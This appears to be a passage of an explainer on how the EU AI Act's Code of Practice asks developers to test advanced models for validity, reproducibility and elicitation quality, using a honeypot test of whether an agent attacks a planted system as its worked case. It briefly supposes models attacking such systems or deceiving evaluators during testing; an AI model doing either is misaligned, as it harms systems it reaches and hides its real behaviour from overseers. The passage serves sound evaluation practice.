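The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them for systemic risks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how they can comply. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that signing the Code is voluntary, but that regulators will presume that companies following it meet the Act's requirements.

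According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The company's honeypot row shows what each could involve.

A score has internal validity if it reflects the behavior the test is meant to measure. Zero attacks is evidence of restraint only if the model noticed the planted system, so the evaluator has to check the transcripts for signs that it did. If the model noticed the system in only 100 of the 300 trials, the upper bound on its attack rate when it notices the system is 3%, not 1%.

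External validity means the result carries over to real use. The company tested a command-line scaffold, but it wants to sell an agent that operates office software. It would need to run a similar test in that product before drawing a conclusion about its customers.

Reproducibility means another team can repeat the test and get a compatible result. The commit hashes and configuration make this possible, as long as the company gives that team access to the same checkpoint and the 60 private problems.

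Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes Appendix 3.2 of the Code as requiring elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimize both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must also match what potential attackers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. One row of the results table may not satisfy both of these conditions, because an attacker's setup can differ greatly from an ordinary customer's.

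For chemical and biological tests, McCaslin and colleagues proposed a more detailed reporting standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). It has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of reporting they consider exemplary. Developers can use it as a checklist while writing a system card, and outsiders can use it to judge whether a card gives enough information to assess a test's quality. The standard suits this field because developers can't safely publish many of the questions but can still describe how they chose, ran and graded them. A card that meets all 28 criteria could still describe a poor test, but readers would be much better able to notice.
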